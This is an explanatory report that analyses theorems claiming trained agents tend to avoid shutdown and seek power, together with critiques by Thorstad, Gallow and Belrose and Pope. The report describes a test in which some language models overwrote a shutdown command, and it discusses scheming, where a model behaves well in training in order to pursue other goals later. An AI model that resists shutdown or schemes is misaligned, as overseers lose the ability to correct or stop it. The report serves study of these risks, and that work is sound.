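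Each state with V greater than 1 provides one such swap. The swaps also produce different goals, because each gives the shutdown state's high reward to a different state. With n such states, the choice is n-fold retargetable away from shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that at least n/(n+1) of the goals in the set lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90 per cent for nine states.

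More distant states need a higher discount rate. If the agent takes three steps to reach a state and then stays there, V is γ²/(1 − γ), which is greater than 1 only if γ is above about 0.618. As γ approaches 1, V becomes greater than 1 for every state the agent can reach and keep revisiting.

These swaps affect only states the agent did not visit in training, so Krakovna and Kramar infer that the permuted goals still fit its training behaviour. This inference is safe if the agent had no way to reach those states during training, but it can fail otherwise. If the agent could have entered one of them but chose not to, a swap that gives that state a very high reward can make the agent's choice suboptimal under the new goal, which then does not belong to the set.

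The assumption that rewards are never negative also matters. Suppose an agent can either shut down, receiving a reward of −0.5 once, or stay forever in one of several other states, receiving −1 at every step. Swapping the shutdown reward with that of another state means that shutdown gives −1, but staying in the other state gives −0.5 at every step, which totals −5 with γ = 0.9. Shutdown is optimal both before and after any such swap. In Turner and colleagues' model, by contrast, a dead agent keeps receiving the reward of its final state forever, so dying does not spare it future penalties.

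Krakovna and Kramar convert a share of goals into a probability by assuming that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. CoinRun gives reason to doubt this. A randomly chosen reward function would assign the unvisited states values that have nothing to do with coins or the ends of levels. The trained agent ran to the end of levels it had not seen, which suggests that it learned something about a feature that old and new levels share. If learned goals usually depend on such features, most of the permuted reward functions in the set are not goals that training would produce.

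Training might also favour power-seeking more than a uniform draw would. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) argues that agents with misaligned goals may behave well in training because they expect supervisors to penalize anything else. They would then earn high reward, which would reinforce the misaligned goals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another way training could produce an agent that avoids shutdown. If the human's goal is for the agent to shut down, but the agent mistakenly learns to value each step towards shutdown for its own sake, it may stay on to keep taking such steps.

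Krakovna and Kramar's approach addresses one of Ngo's objections, because the approach concerns what an agent does with its learned goal in a new situation. It does not address his example of rule-following agents, because it assumes that the agent has a goal over states and pursues it optimally. Krakovna and Kramar list most of these assumptions and call for research on how likely they are to hold. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that the informal argument from instrumental convergence needs strong additional premises to show that shutting down AI systems will be catastrophically difficult.

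### Experiments that vary the objective

As of October 2026, no experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained agents on permuted versions of an objective and counted how often they avoid shutdown or keep their options open. A small one would be easy to design. With four final states, one of them shutdown, there are 24 ways to assign four different rewards, so training 50 agents on each assignment would take 1,200 runs. If training treated all four states alike, at least 18 of the 24 assignments should make survival at least as likely as shutdown. Researchers could then make the other three states harder to reach and see when the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears.

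Existing tests on language models don't vary the training objective. In one test described in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), models were told to shut down partway through a series of maths problems. Some of them overwrote the shutdown command, in some cases despite explicit instructions not to. Being shut down prevents a model from finishing almost any task that still needs time, a point that *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes about goals in general. Such a test can show whether a model acts to protect an unfinished task, but not what share of possible objectives would have led training to produce a model that does so.

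Other researchers compare models at different stages or amounts of training. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models with more reinforcement learning from human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. That study measured questionnaire answers, not actions. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) runs six kinds of test, including shutdown evasion and self-copying, on successive checkpoints of the language model OLMo-3. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 1, and answers above 0.5 count as instances of instrumental convergence. Both designs could show whether further training makes such answers more common, but the training criterion concerns what happens when the same training process receives a different reward function.

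## What a tendency across parameter settings says about a particular system

The counting theorem counts the parameter settings that produce a tendency, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular system has one of those settings. Similarly, an experimenter who trained agents on every permuted version of an objective could count the versions that lead agents to avoid shutdown, but still wouldn't know which version anyone is going to use.

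Suppose a maximizer chooses among five outcomes, with shutdown in A and four ways of staying on in B. It is 4-fold retargetable from A to B, so at least 80 per cent of each orbit weakly favours B. If the five utilities are all different, the orbit has 120 members, of which 96 favour B and 24 favour A. A designer who wants the system to shut down can pick one of the 24. The maximizer then shuts down every time, and the other 96 settings have no effect on what it does. If the maximizer were 1,000,000-fold retargetable, the designer would have a much smaller share of the orbit to pick from, but the result would be the same.

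Turner and Tadepalli mostly make claims about parameter settings, but they sometimes leave out that qualification. For example, they write that once reinforcement learning is capable enough, "trained agents will tend to seek power in the real world". That follows only if the reward functions people use are roughly a fair sample of each orbit.

### From counts to probabilities

The count becomes a probability if we also assume that our *prior*, the probability distribution that expresses our uncertainty about the setting, is *permutation-symmetric*, meaning that all members of an orbit are equally likely. The distribution from which Tarsney's random agents get their goals has this property. Under such a prior, a setting drawn from any orbit favours A with probability at most 1/(n + 1). Since this holds in every orbit, it also holds on average, so the system's setting weakly favours B with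 probability at least n/(n + 1).

The prior need not be exactly symmetric. Suppose no member of an orbit is more than k times as likely as any other, and let w be the probability of the least likely one. If a settings favour A, their total probability is at most k·a·w, while the settings that favour B have a total of at least n·a·w. The probability of a setting that favours A is therefore at most

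k/(k + n).

With n = 4 and k = 4, this bound is one half, so the count no longer shows which set the system is more likely to favour. With n = 1,000,000, the bound reaches one half only when k is a million. Even that threshold offers little safety in practice, because nobody will ever write down most of the possible reward functions over a million states. Their probability is practically zero, so no useful k exists.

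### Goals that people would choose

People choose reward functions for a reason, and they usually choose simple ones. A reader pointed out to Turner that his approach relies on sets of utility functions closed under permutation, whereas people tend to specify functions that are continuous or depend on only a few quantities. The reader expected the basic argument to hold for most such functions but wasn't sure how far it would generalize. Turner replied that he had meant to include this in his list of limitations.

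Restricting the parameter set Θ to the settings that designers actually use can reverse a tendency. Suppose a robot moves in a corridor of five cells, and its designers use only two reward functions. From left to right, the rewards are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 to make it go right, and 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 to make it go left. Let A contain the two end cells and B the three middle cells. Of the 120 ways to assign these rewards to the cells, 72 lead a reward-maximizing robot to a middle cell and 48 lead it to an end cell. But both of the designers' functions lead it to an end cell. If Θ contains only those two functions, the robot is not retargetable from A to B, and the tendency is toward A instead of B.

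To restrict Θ in this way, an analyst has to know which settings people would use. Turner and Tadepalli mostly avoid this question in their examples by using sets that contain every permutation of their members, such as all assignments of real numbers to outcomes, or all assignments of different positive values to the items in Montezuma's Revenge.

Restricting Θ can also make the tendency stronger. If designers reward agents only for finishing tasks that take time, every reward function they use might favour staying on. When the relevant set is not closed under permutation, the theorem may not apply, but this does not show that the system is safe.

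In reply to the point about designers, Turner argues that having more ways to get something wrong makes it more likely a priori that people did. He concludes that designers must either really know what they are doing or use processes that are hard to get wrong.

How much n matters depends on how skilled the designers are. Suppose they want A and deliberately pick a setting that produces it with probability s. Otherwise, they draw a setting at random from the orbit. For a maximizer with n + 1 outcomes, one of them in A, and all utilities different, the probability of getting A is

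s + (1 − s)/(n + 1).

| | n = 4 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 0.20 | 0.000001 |
| s = 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

A large n means that designers are unlikely to succeed by luck, but this matters little if they usually succeed on purpose. Turner's argument is therefore strong if s is close to zero, but the theorem gives no information about s.

Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that they have not proved that people will build AI systems that seek power against human interests. They list three situations in which their results are not worrying or do not apply:

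- The system is aligned with human interests. People would want a robotic cartographer to prevent itself from being deactivated, for example.
- The system's decision-making is not retargetable.
- The system is retargetable over actions, not final outcomes.

A retargetable system would count as aligned if its designers picked a good setting. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem does not assume a finite environment, but they do not yet see how to apply it to environments that have infinitely many states and that the agent can only partly observe. This limitation matters because they motivate the paper partly by pointing out that agents can't fully observe the real world.

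### Thorstad on wanting power and wanting too much of it

Even with a reliable probability that a system avoids shutdown, one could not yet conclude that it would be dangerous. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- *Goal realization*: some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
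- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

Thorstad illustrates the gap between the first two claims with money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The gap between ordinary and catastrophic pursuit is wider, since many people want a salary but very few want to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

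Thorstad takes the best-known argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The argument ends with AI systems completely disempowering humanity, so it depends on catastrophic goal pursuit.

The retargetability theorem comes closest to describing goal pursuit, since p(B | θ) describes what a procedure brings about rather than what would be useful to it. But the theorem doesn't measure how much power the procedure seeks. One could try to represent power through the choice of sets, letting A contain futures in which people stay in control and B futures in which an AI system has taken over. If B contained many copies of A, most permuted utility functions would favour takeover. However, an attempted takeover can fail, so the system would be choosing a gamble, which is not a copy of a guaranteed outcome.

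### Thorstad's objections and the 2022 theorem

Thorstad objects to the 2021 model of optimal policies, but expects many of his objections to apply to the theorems that build on it. His complaint about *premise shifting* does apply to the 2022 theorem. Turner and colleagues argue that agents tend to avoid shutdown. This tendency would help explain why people could not easily stop an agent that already wanted to disempower humanity, but it is not a reason to expect agents to want that.

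Turner and colleagues' definition of power does not fill this gap. Under their definition, a more powerful agent is better able to achieve its goals, but Thorstad points out that those goals might be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. He also cites Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. The 2022 generalization does not fill the gap either, because its counting theorem does not involve shutdown or power.

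Thorstad also argues that if the counting argument were right, designers could easily remove the threat. In his *Dreamland* example, they replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which the agent can move through freely but never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so most reward functions favour entering it.

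Defenders of the theorem could accept this conclusion, but then designers could make agents safe by teaching them about Dreamland. Defenders could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the Dreamland states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad finds this plausible, but it means that the number of states does not predict what the agent will do. It is then unclear why it should matter that there is only one shutdown state but many in which the agent survives.

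Suppose an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward can stay forever in either of two ordinary states or in any of 20 Dreamland states. By the 2022 results, it tends, with strength 10, to end up in Dreamland. But if every plausible reward function gives all 20 Dreamland states the same reward, the permutations behind the factor of 10 turn plausible reward functions into implausible ones. It then makes more sense to count Dreamland as one outcome. If the three outcomes have different rewards, four of the six ways to assign those rewards send the agent to an ordinary state.

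The direction of the tendency thus depends on which outcomes a plausible goal would distinguish, and the theorem does not establish this. It is reasonable to assume that most goals distinguish among the many things a running system could do in the world, and that few distinguish among ways of counting sheep.

Thorstad's third objection is that permuted goals have no influence on the agent. He imagines an agent that assigns a value of 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of two states in a first room, and 1 to each of two states in a second. Swapping the value of shutdown with that of a state in the second room would make the agent go there. But the agent acts on the values it has, so it shuts down. If it is unsure what its reward will be, it already accounts for that uncertainty when it maximizes expected reward.

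He thinks the most natural way to make the count relevant is to claim that the agent was lucky, because a slightly different design or training environment could easily have given it permuted values. He doubts this for agents that can learn values reasonably well. For example, a man who could help an old lady cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her might value these options at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 permutations of these values, 18 favour a crime. It does not follow that the man narrowly escaped becoming a criminal, because genes and upbringing do not assign values to actions at random.

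This objection applies fully to the 2022 theorem, which compares a procedure's behaviour at different settings but does not show how easily one setting could have replaced another. *The Veto Variable* argues that AI systems have reason to evade human oversight, but it also describes the theorem's tendencies as "not facts about any fixed agent". Thorstad objects that Turner and Tadepalli's speculation about rewards shaping internal goals goes well beyond their formal results and needs its own detailed argument. Even if rewards do shape internal goals, different rewards need not produce all the permuted goals equally often.

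But the old lady example assumes a man with ordinary moral motives, and part of the dispute is whether training gives AI systems such motives. Thorstad notes that language models show considerable moral understanding. He asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up the research, its answer was no. However, an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about how a system would act, and Thorstad himself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation.

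Three complaints from his 2024 working paper apply less well to the 2022 theorem. One is that power-seeking theorems assume almost nothing about designers. The 2022 definition can account for designers by excluding settings from Θ, although Turner and Tadepalli make little use of this.

Another objection is that the theorems treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but model them with simple forms of reinforcement learning. A decision function avoids this problem because it leaves out how the agent thinks. But it still needs a parameter whose entries can be permuted, and it is not obvious what that parameter would be for an agent that weighs reasons for and against shutting down.

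Finally, Thorstad objects that the theorems leave out moral understanding and motivation. The choices of an agent that refuses to bring about certain outcomes because of what they are are not invariant under joint permutation, so the theorem on expected utility does not cover them.

### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

Thorstad doubts that a permuted goal could easily have come about. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that the desires of an AI agent, whom he calls Sia, are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices this makes likely.

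Like Thorstad, he distinguishes what would be useful to Sia from what it would be rational for her to pursue, given the drawbacks, the risks and her alternatives. For instance, if her only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would just delay the delivery.

Gallow represents Sia's desires by assigning a number to each way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for worlds she likes better. He assumes that the numbers are independent, have the same average, and are as likely to fall a given distance above it as below. Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of two acts with different expected consequences. This is because reflecting every number around the average, so that a world 3 points above it moves to 3 points below, reverses her preference between the acts, and the reflected desires are as likely as the original ones.

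This result is compatible with the counting theorem. In the Pac-Man example, the ghost beats the cherry in half the versions and beats the apple in half, but it beats both in only a third. If Gallow's numbers all have the same distribution, the prior is permutation-symmetric, and a maximizer survives with probability 2/3.

He finds three biases in what Sia is likely to do. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose she can choose one certain outcome or either of two gambles, each with four other equally likely outcomes. A gamble's expected utility is the average of four utilities, so it varies half as much as a single utility. If the utilities are normally distributed, the certain outcome is best with probability about 0.40, and each gamble with probability about 0.30.

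The other two biases are towards preserving her present desires and towards acts that give her more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources, although in particular decisions these may coincide with having more choices. He concludes that his results at best weakly support the claim that superintelligent AI would lead to catastrophe by default.

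The biases can also conflict, since an act that leaves more choices open may leave more to chance. In an online discussion of his paper, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision. One critic objected that none of his models includes anything like acquiring resources, so they could not show whether there is a bias toward doing so. Another argued that similar worlds should have similar values, which violates the independence assumption. When people doubted his distribution, Gallow asked which one he should use instead. Anyone who rejects a permutation-symmetric prior but still wants a probability from the counting theorem also has to choose a different prior.

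### The dispute over counting goals

If an AI system's goals come from training, the relevant distribution is the one that training produces. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that we can't find that distribution by counting goals. They respond to an argument by Carlsmith about *scheming*, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. According to the argument, a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward, whereas a system that does not scheme needs fairly specific goals, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general pattern: there are many more Xs than Ys, so without a strong reason to expect Ys, we are much more likely to get Xs.

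Belrose and Pope apply the same pattern to a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers, and a function that fits the examples could give any of 19,999 answers for each of the other pairs. Almost all such functions get most new sums wrong, but the trained network in the experiment they cite generalized. An inability to represent the bad functions does not explain this, because Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data.

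Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to each possibility when there is no reason to favour one. They point out that its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities, which is also the problem with Dreamland.

The addition example shows that what a network learns can be far from a uniform draw from everything that fits its training data. Like CoinRun, it is a reason to doubt Krakovna and Kramar's assumption of a uniform draw. It does not contradict the counting theorem, which does not specify how likely each setting is. Belrose and Pope also doubt that trained networks will have a separate internal goal at all. They hold that attributing a goal to a system just summarizes its behaviour, so there may be no internal utility function to permute.

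In reply, one commenter conceded that a uniform distribution over goals was a very bad model. Carlsmith had already told Belrose and Pope that he found a "hazy" version of his argument more convincing. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves real weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope answered that the same reasoning would apply to networks that memorize their examples and fail on new ones. Turner, who had seen a draft of their essay, also rejected the prominent counting arguments for deceptive AI.

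Another commenter objected that networks generalize well today because researchers deliberately developed techniques for that purpose, and that nobody has comparable techniques for preventing scheming. If so, the success of those techniques does not show that it was unreasonable to expect poor generalization before they existed.

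## Where the formal property and the idea of retargetable search come apart

It is unclear whether the definition of parametric retargetability picks out the right procedures, because it includes some that nobody can redirect and excludes some that anybody can. The name suggests a procedure that someone can point at different targets, like the systems Flint and Wentworth described, which have a small slot for the target and pursue each target competently.

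### Procedures that ignore their input

As before, A contains death by ghost and B contains the two fruits. A Pac-Man player who always eats the apple satisfies the definition for every n, because no setting favours A. An analyst can show that he is retargetable for n = 1,000,000 by listing, a million times, the permutation that moves nothing. The permutations don't have to redirect his choice, because there is no setting favouring A to apply them to.

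Turner and Tadepalli do not discuss the apple-eater, but they call the random chooser "trivially" retargetable, and it passes for the same reason. Both pass because B contains the fruits, which they favour over the ghost at every setting. If the analyst swaps the two sets, so that A contains the fruits and B the ghost, both procedures favour A at every setting. No permutation changes that, so both fail.

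A procedure can become more retargetable in the formal sense by responding less to its target. Suppose the player uses Boltzmann choice and Θ contains only the six versions of the utilities 10, 5 and 0. At temperature 1, he is 2-fold retargetable from death to fruit. At temperature 20, his choice depends so weakly on utility that no version makes death more likely than fruit, so he is n-fold retargetable for every n. The change happens at a temperature of about 10.4, where the ghost's probability falls to one half even when it has the highest utility.

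### A dial that always works

Conversely, the machine with a dial that produces fruit at 1 and the ghost at 2 to 6 is easy to retarget, since turning the dial to 1 always produces fruit. But it fails the definition for every n, because no single permutation moves all five ghost positions to 1.

In one informal passage, Turner and Tadepalli describe their retargetable examples in a way that would also fit this machine. They write that for every setting at which the procedure chooses the ghost over the fruit, some permutation of that setting reverses the choice. The definition is stricter because it requires the same permutation to work for all of these settings.

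An engineer who wants to make a maximizer safe by retargeting it can get any available outcome for certain if they can write its utility function. Wentworth hoped to do roughly this with a network's search process. Yet under this strict definition, if there are 1,001 outcomes, the maximizer is 1,000-fold retargetable *away* from the intended one and not retargetable towards it. This is because the definition compares how many settings favour each side, whereas Wentworth's plan requires only one good setting that the engineer can find.

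### Retargeting in one direction

The Pac-Man maximizer has the same asymmetry. As Turner and Tadepalli note, he is retargetable from death (A) to fruit (B) but not from fruit to death, because B has two outcomes and A has one. In the everyday sense, he can also be retargeted from fruit to death, because swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry a second time restores the original setting, in which he dies.

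No single permutation works for every survival setting. To move the agent from the cherry to the ghost, a permutation has to give the ghost the cherry's utility, but to move the agent there from the apple, it has to give the ghost the apple's utility.

The size of the sets explains this for a maximizer, but not in general. For example, the machine with one fruit position is 5-fold retargetable from the two fruits to the single ghost.

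One could try to capture full redirectability by requiring the property in both directions between every two outcomes. The maximizer would pass, since swapping the utilities of any two outcomes redirects him from one to the other. But by the counting theorem, a procedure that picks exactly one outcome at each setting would pass only if it picked every outcome at equally many settings in each orbit. A dial with four positions for the ghost, one for the cherry and one for the apple would fail, although it can reach all three. The random chooser would pass, because it gives every outcome the same probability.

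### What n measures

The number n does not measure the range of targets a procedure can reach, as two dials with 100 positions show. The first gives the ghost at position 1 and the cherry at the other 99. It is 99-fold retargetable from the ghost to the cherry, although it can reach only two outcomes. The second gives a different outcome at each position. If A contains 50 of these outcomes and B the other 50, the dial is only 1-fold retargetable from A to B.

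When permutations can rearrange a dial's positions in any way, and at least one position favours A, the largest possible n is the number of positions favouring B divided by the number favouring A, rounded down. A reader commenting on Turner and Tadepalli's results noted that these comparisons do not form cycles for procedures that pick each outcome with probability 0 or 1.

With utility functions, the ratio of settings that lead to B to those that lead to A may not be enough to establish retargetability. There are six ways to assign the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to the ghost, the cherry and the apple, in that order. Suppose a procedure picks A at (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2), and B at the other four. It has an orbit-level tendency of strength 2 because it picks B at twice as many settings as A, but it is not 2-fold retargetable.

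To check this, one can go through all six permutations. The one that moves nothing leaves both settings in A, and each of the two that rotate all three numbers turns one of the settings into the other. Only the three swaps remain:

| Swap | (1, 2, 3) becomes | (3, 1, 2) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost and cherry | (2, 1, 3) | (1, 3, 2) |
| Ghost and apple | (3, 2, 1) | (2, 1, 3) |
| Cherry and apple | (1, 3, 2) | (3, 2, 1) |

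Every swap redirects both settings, but any two swaps have a result in common, which violates the requirement that different permutations give different settings. The converse of the counting theorem is therefore false, because every orbit can have n times as many settings for B as for A without the procedure being n-fold retargetable.

### A search and a look-up table

Wentworth's proposal requires a search inside the network. The definition can't be used to detect one, because p(X | θ) gives only how likely the outcomes are at each setting. Suppose two programs choose for the Pac-Man player, again with only the six versions of 10, 5 and 0. One examines all three outcomes and picks the one with the highest utility. The other looks up its choice in a table with one row for each of the six utility functions. The two programs always make the same choice, so both are 2-fold retargetable from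 death to fruit.

A table with one row for each ranking of the outcomes soon becomes too big to store. It would need 3,628,800 rows for ten outcomes with different utilities, and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. This fits Wentworth's argument that a compact network would reuse one search, but the decision function does not include how much storage a procedure needs.

Exhaustive search is also impractical in large problems. Turner and Tadepalli note that searching every possible course of play to the final step would reveal a maximizer's choice in Montezuma's Revenge. With five actions available at each of 1,000 steps, there are 5¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁹⁹, sequences to search.

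A search and a table also behave differently when something other than the target changes. Suppose one program plans a route through the maze and another replays a stored route. If the ghost moves into the corridor, the planner can find a way around it, but the other program walks into it. The definition varies only θ, so it does not test how the procedure performs in a new environment. Flint's definition comes closer, because it requires an optimizing system to reach its target despite disturbances.

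The table below compares five procedures by the informal marks of retargetable search and by the formal property:

| Procedure | Input redirects it | Competent at each target | Outcomes it can reach | Searches | Retargetable from death to fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always eats the apple | no | no | 1 | no | for every n |
| Random chooser | no | no | 3, by chance | no | for every n |
| Dial with fruit only at 1 | yes | yes | 2 | no | no |
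| Maximizer that searches | yes | yes | 3 | yes | 2-fold |
| Table of the maximizer's choices | yes | yes | 3 | no | 2-fold |

Turner and Tadepalli work out the results for the random chooser and the maximizer. The other three results come from applying their definition to procedures they do not consider.

### Choices that the analyst makes

All of these results depend on the analyst's choice of A, B, Θ and the way permutations act on Θ. Earlier examples showed how much the first three matter. In Montezuma's Revenge, the larger set is fatal when comparing actions but safe when comparing final screens. The Pac-Man maximizer loses the property if Θ contains only settings at which the ghost is best.

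The way permutations act can matter just as much. The numerical chooser gives the ghost at 1 and fruit at 2 to 6. If permutations can rearrange all six numbers, it is 5-fold retargetable from the ghost to fruit. If they can only exchange 1 and 2, these form one orbit in which 1 gives the ghost and 2 gives fruit. Every other number is alone in its orbit, so the chooser is only 1-fold retargetable. If they can only exchange 2 and 3, no permutation moves 1, so the chooser is not retargetable.

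With infinitely many settings, this choice can even reverse the direction of the tendency. Suppose the parameter is a positive whole number, and a procedure gives fruit at the multiples of 6 and the ghost at all other numbers. One analyst divides the numbers into blocks of six (1 to 6, 7 to 12 and so on) and allows permutations within each block. Every block has five ghost settings and one fruit setting, so the procedure is 5-fold retargetable from fruit to the ghost.

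Another analyst puts 1 in a block with 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30, puts 2 in a block with the next five multiples of 6, and continues this way. Every number still belongs to exactly one block, but each block has five fruit settings and one ghost setting, so the same procedure is 5-fold retargetable from the ghost to fruit.

The second grouping is contrived, and exchanging the utilities of two outcomes is much more natural. But the exchange is natural because the numbers represent utilities, and the definition does not require the permutations to have any interpretation.

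An analyst may also have good reason to use fewer permutations. In the same discussion of Turner and Tadepalli's results, the reader found that a version of the argument that averages over orbits also works with a smaller group of permutations. The conclusion then holds for more prior distributions. For example, if the group contains only the swap of two states' utilities, the prior has to treat only those two states alike, rather than every state, as the full group of permutations would require.

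For some systems, it is unclear what permuting the input would mean. Another reader asked how language models, if they turned out to be useful, would get around the theorems. A user can redirect such a model by rewriting the prompt, which fits the informal idea of retargetable search well, but a prompt is not a list of utilities. Swapping "train" and "flight" in "Book a train, not a flight" gives a sensible new request, while most of the 360 ways to arrange the six words give nonsense. If Θ contains only those two requests and the model obeys both, the model is 1-fold retargetable in each direction, but if Θ contains all 360 arrangements, whether it is retargetable depends mostly on how it responds to nonsense.

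### Why the definition is built this way

The definition's purpose explains many of these mismatches. Turner and Tadepalli present it as a sufficient condition for tendencies across parameter settings, and they wanted it to cover procedures whose choices nobody can calculate. If the definition required an internal search, no one could apply it to a training run without first working out how the resulting networks make decisions. Leaving out that requirement avoids this work, but it also means the definition doesn't distinguish a search from a lookup table.

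The counting theorem still holds in the vacuous cases. If no setting favours A, the theorem guarantees only that at least n × 0 = 0 settings favour B, which is true of any procedure. Excluding these cases would make the theorem narrower but no more accurate. It would also rule out the badly trained bandit, which ends up in B more often than in A under every reward function.

The vacuous cases weaken the theorem as an explanation. Turner and Tadepalli write that retargetability is "sufficient to cause power-seeking tendencies". The apple-eater survives under every utility function, but changing his utilities has no effect on him, so the possibility of changing them cannot explain his survival. An explanation based on retargetability should therefore also require that at least one setting favours A. If one does, changing the setting of a retargetable procedure can change which set the procedure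 favours. This extra condition excludes the apple-eater and the random chooser but keeps the maximizer.

The property is asymmetric so that the theorem can show that most settings favour B. If it had to hold in both directions, every orbit would need as many settings favouring A as favouring B.

### When a search satisfies the definition

A search has the formal property if it meets the conditions of Theorem A.13. A planner that ranks plans by expected utility is EU-determined by design, but whether B contains copies of A, and whether the copying permutations leave the set of options unchanged, depends on what the planner can bring about.

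Real planners consider only some of the available plans. Turner suggested applying the theorem only to the outcomes that a planner knows how to bring about. He argued that the result still holds if the outcomes in this smaller set that require power contain n copies of the outcomes that do not, even if the planner overlooks most of what it could do. The permutations that produce the copies must then preserve the smaller set.

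The result depends on which targets the planner is good at reaching. Turner gave an example of a learning algorithm that chooses among a trillion actions, each leading to one of three outcomes. Only two actions lead to the first outcome, and the rest are split evenly between the other two outcomes. With limited time to explore, the algorithm will almost certainly never find the first outcome, however high its reward.

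Suppose the algorithm finds only two of the three outcomes and ends up with the better one. If the three rewards are all different, it ends up with each of these two outcomes in three of the six ways to assign the rewards. If A contains one outcome it finds and B contains the other two outcomes, the algorithm is 1-fold retargetable from A to B. If it could find all three, it would be 2-fold retargetable.

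Poor skill can also remove the property altogether. Suppose a Pac-Man player always heads for the outcome with the highest utility. He reaches the cherry on 90 per cent of his attempts but the apple on only 30 per cent, and the ghost catches him whenever he fails. A second player has the same skills but takes his chances into account when he decides where to go. Their probabilities of survival are:

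| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Heads for the best outcome | Weighs his chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The first player responds to every change in his utilities, but he is so bad at getting the apple that he is more likely to die than to survive in four of the six versions. He is therefore not retargetable from death to fruit.

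The second player chooses differently in the last row. The expected utility of trying for the apple is 0.3 × 10 = 3, and that of trying for the cherry is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so he goes for the cherry. Three versions now favour survival and three favour death. Swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry turns each of the three death versions into a survival version, which makes him 1-fold retargetable.

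A lack of skill can help or hinder a procedure in meeting the formal definition, depending on whether its failures lead to A or B. These players die when they fail, and DQN stays in the first room, so in both cases failure leads to A. The random chooser has no skill, but two thirds of its choices are in B. If the first player improved enough to reach the apple on 60 per cent of his attempts, four versions would favour survival, and he would be 2-fold retargetable without any change in how he picks his target.

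## Other formal definitions of redirectability

The apple-eater meets the permutation definition although nobody can redirect it, while the dial with fruit at position 1 and the ghost at positions 2 to 6 does not meet it although anyone can redirect the dial. Other formal definitions from control theory, causal modelling and information theory classify these procedures differently. The published work does not discuss Pac-Man players or dials, so this report works out their classifications from the published definitions.

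### A setting for every target

The dial is easy to redirect because each of its two results has at least one position that produces it. Control theorists call the corresponding property of a physical system *controllability*. Rudolf Kalman first formalized it in 1960, according to IEEE's *Controllability*. Under his definition, as Gilbert (1963) reports it, a system is controllable if some control action can take it from any starting state to any desired state in a finite time.

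Pac-Man's world is not controllable in this sense because no input revives a dead player. A definition tied to one starting state fits better. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* calls a system controllable at a starting state if, for every final state, at least one control input takes the system from the starting state to that final state. If we replace the control input with the targeting parameter, we can say that a procedure *covers* a class of outcomes when, for each outcome x in the class, some θ in Θ gives p({x} | θ) = 1.

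The maximizer covers all three Pac-Man outcomes, the apple-eater covers only the apple, and the random chooser covers none. The dial covers the ghost and one fruit, and would still do so with a thousand ghost positions. But coverage, like retargetability, depends on Θ. *Classical controllability* gives the example of a state that changes at a rate u between 0 and 1. The state can never decrease, so no allowed input takes it from 1 to 0, although an input of −1 would.

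A covering procedure may not produce the outcome that its setting appears to specify. The player who always picks the outcome with the lowest utility covers all three outcomes, since giving the cherry, for example, the lowest utility makes him pick it. But an engineer who gives the cherry the highest utility never gets it. A *goal-conditioned policy*, by contrast, receives the goal itself as an input, so one can check whether it reaches that goal.

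Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, trained networks to estimate how much reward an agent can collect from a state s when its goal is g. The goal g is the targeting parameter here, although the paper uses θ for the network's weights. Schaul and colleagues scored agents that acted on these estimates, on a scale where acting at random gets 0 and acting optimally gets 1. In a small grid world with deadly lava, a network trained on half of the possible goals also performed usefully on the other half. In a maze with four rooms, an agent using a network trained only on goals in three rooms could reach goals in the fourth.

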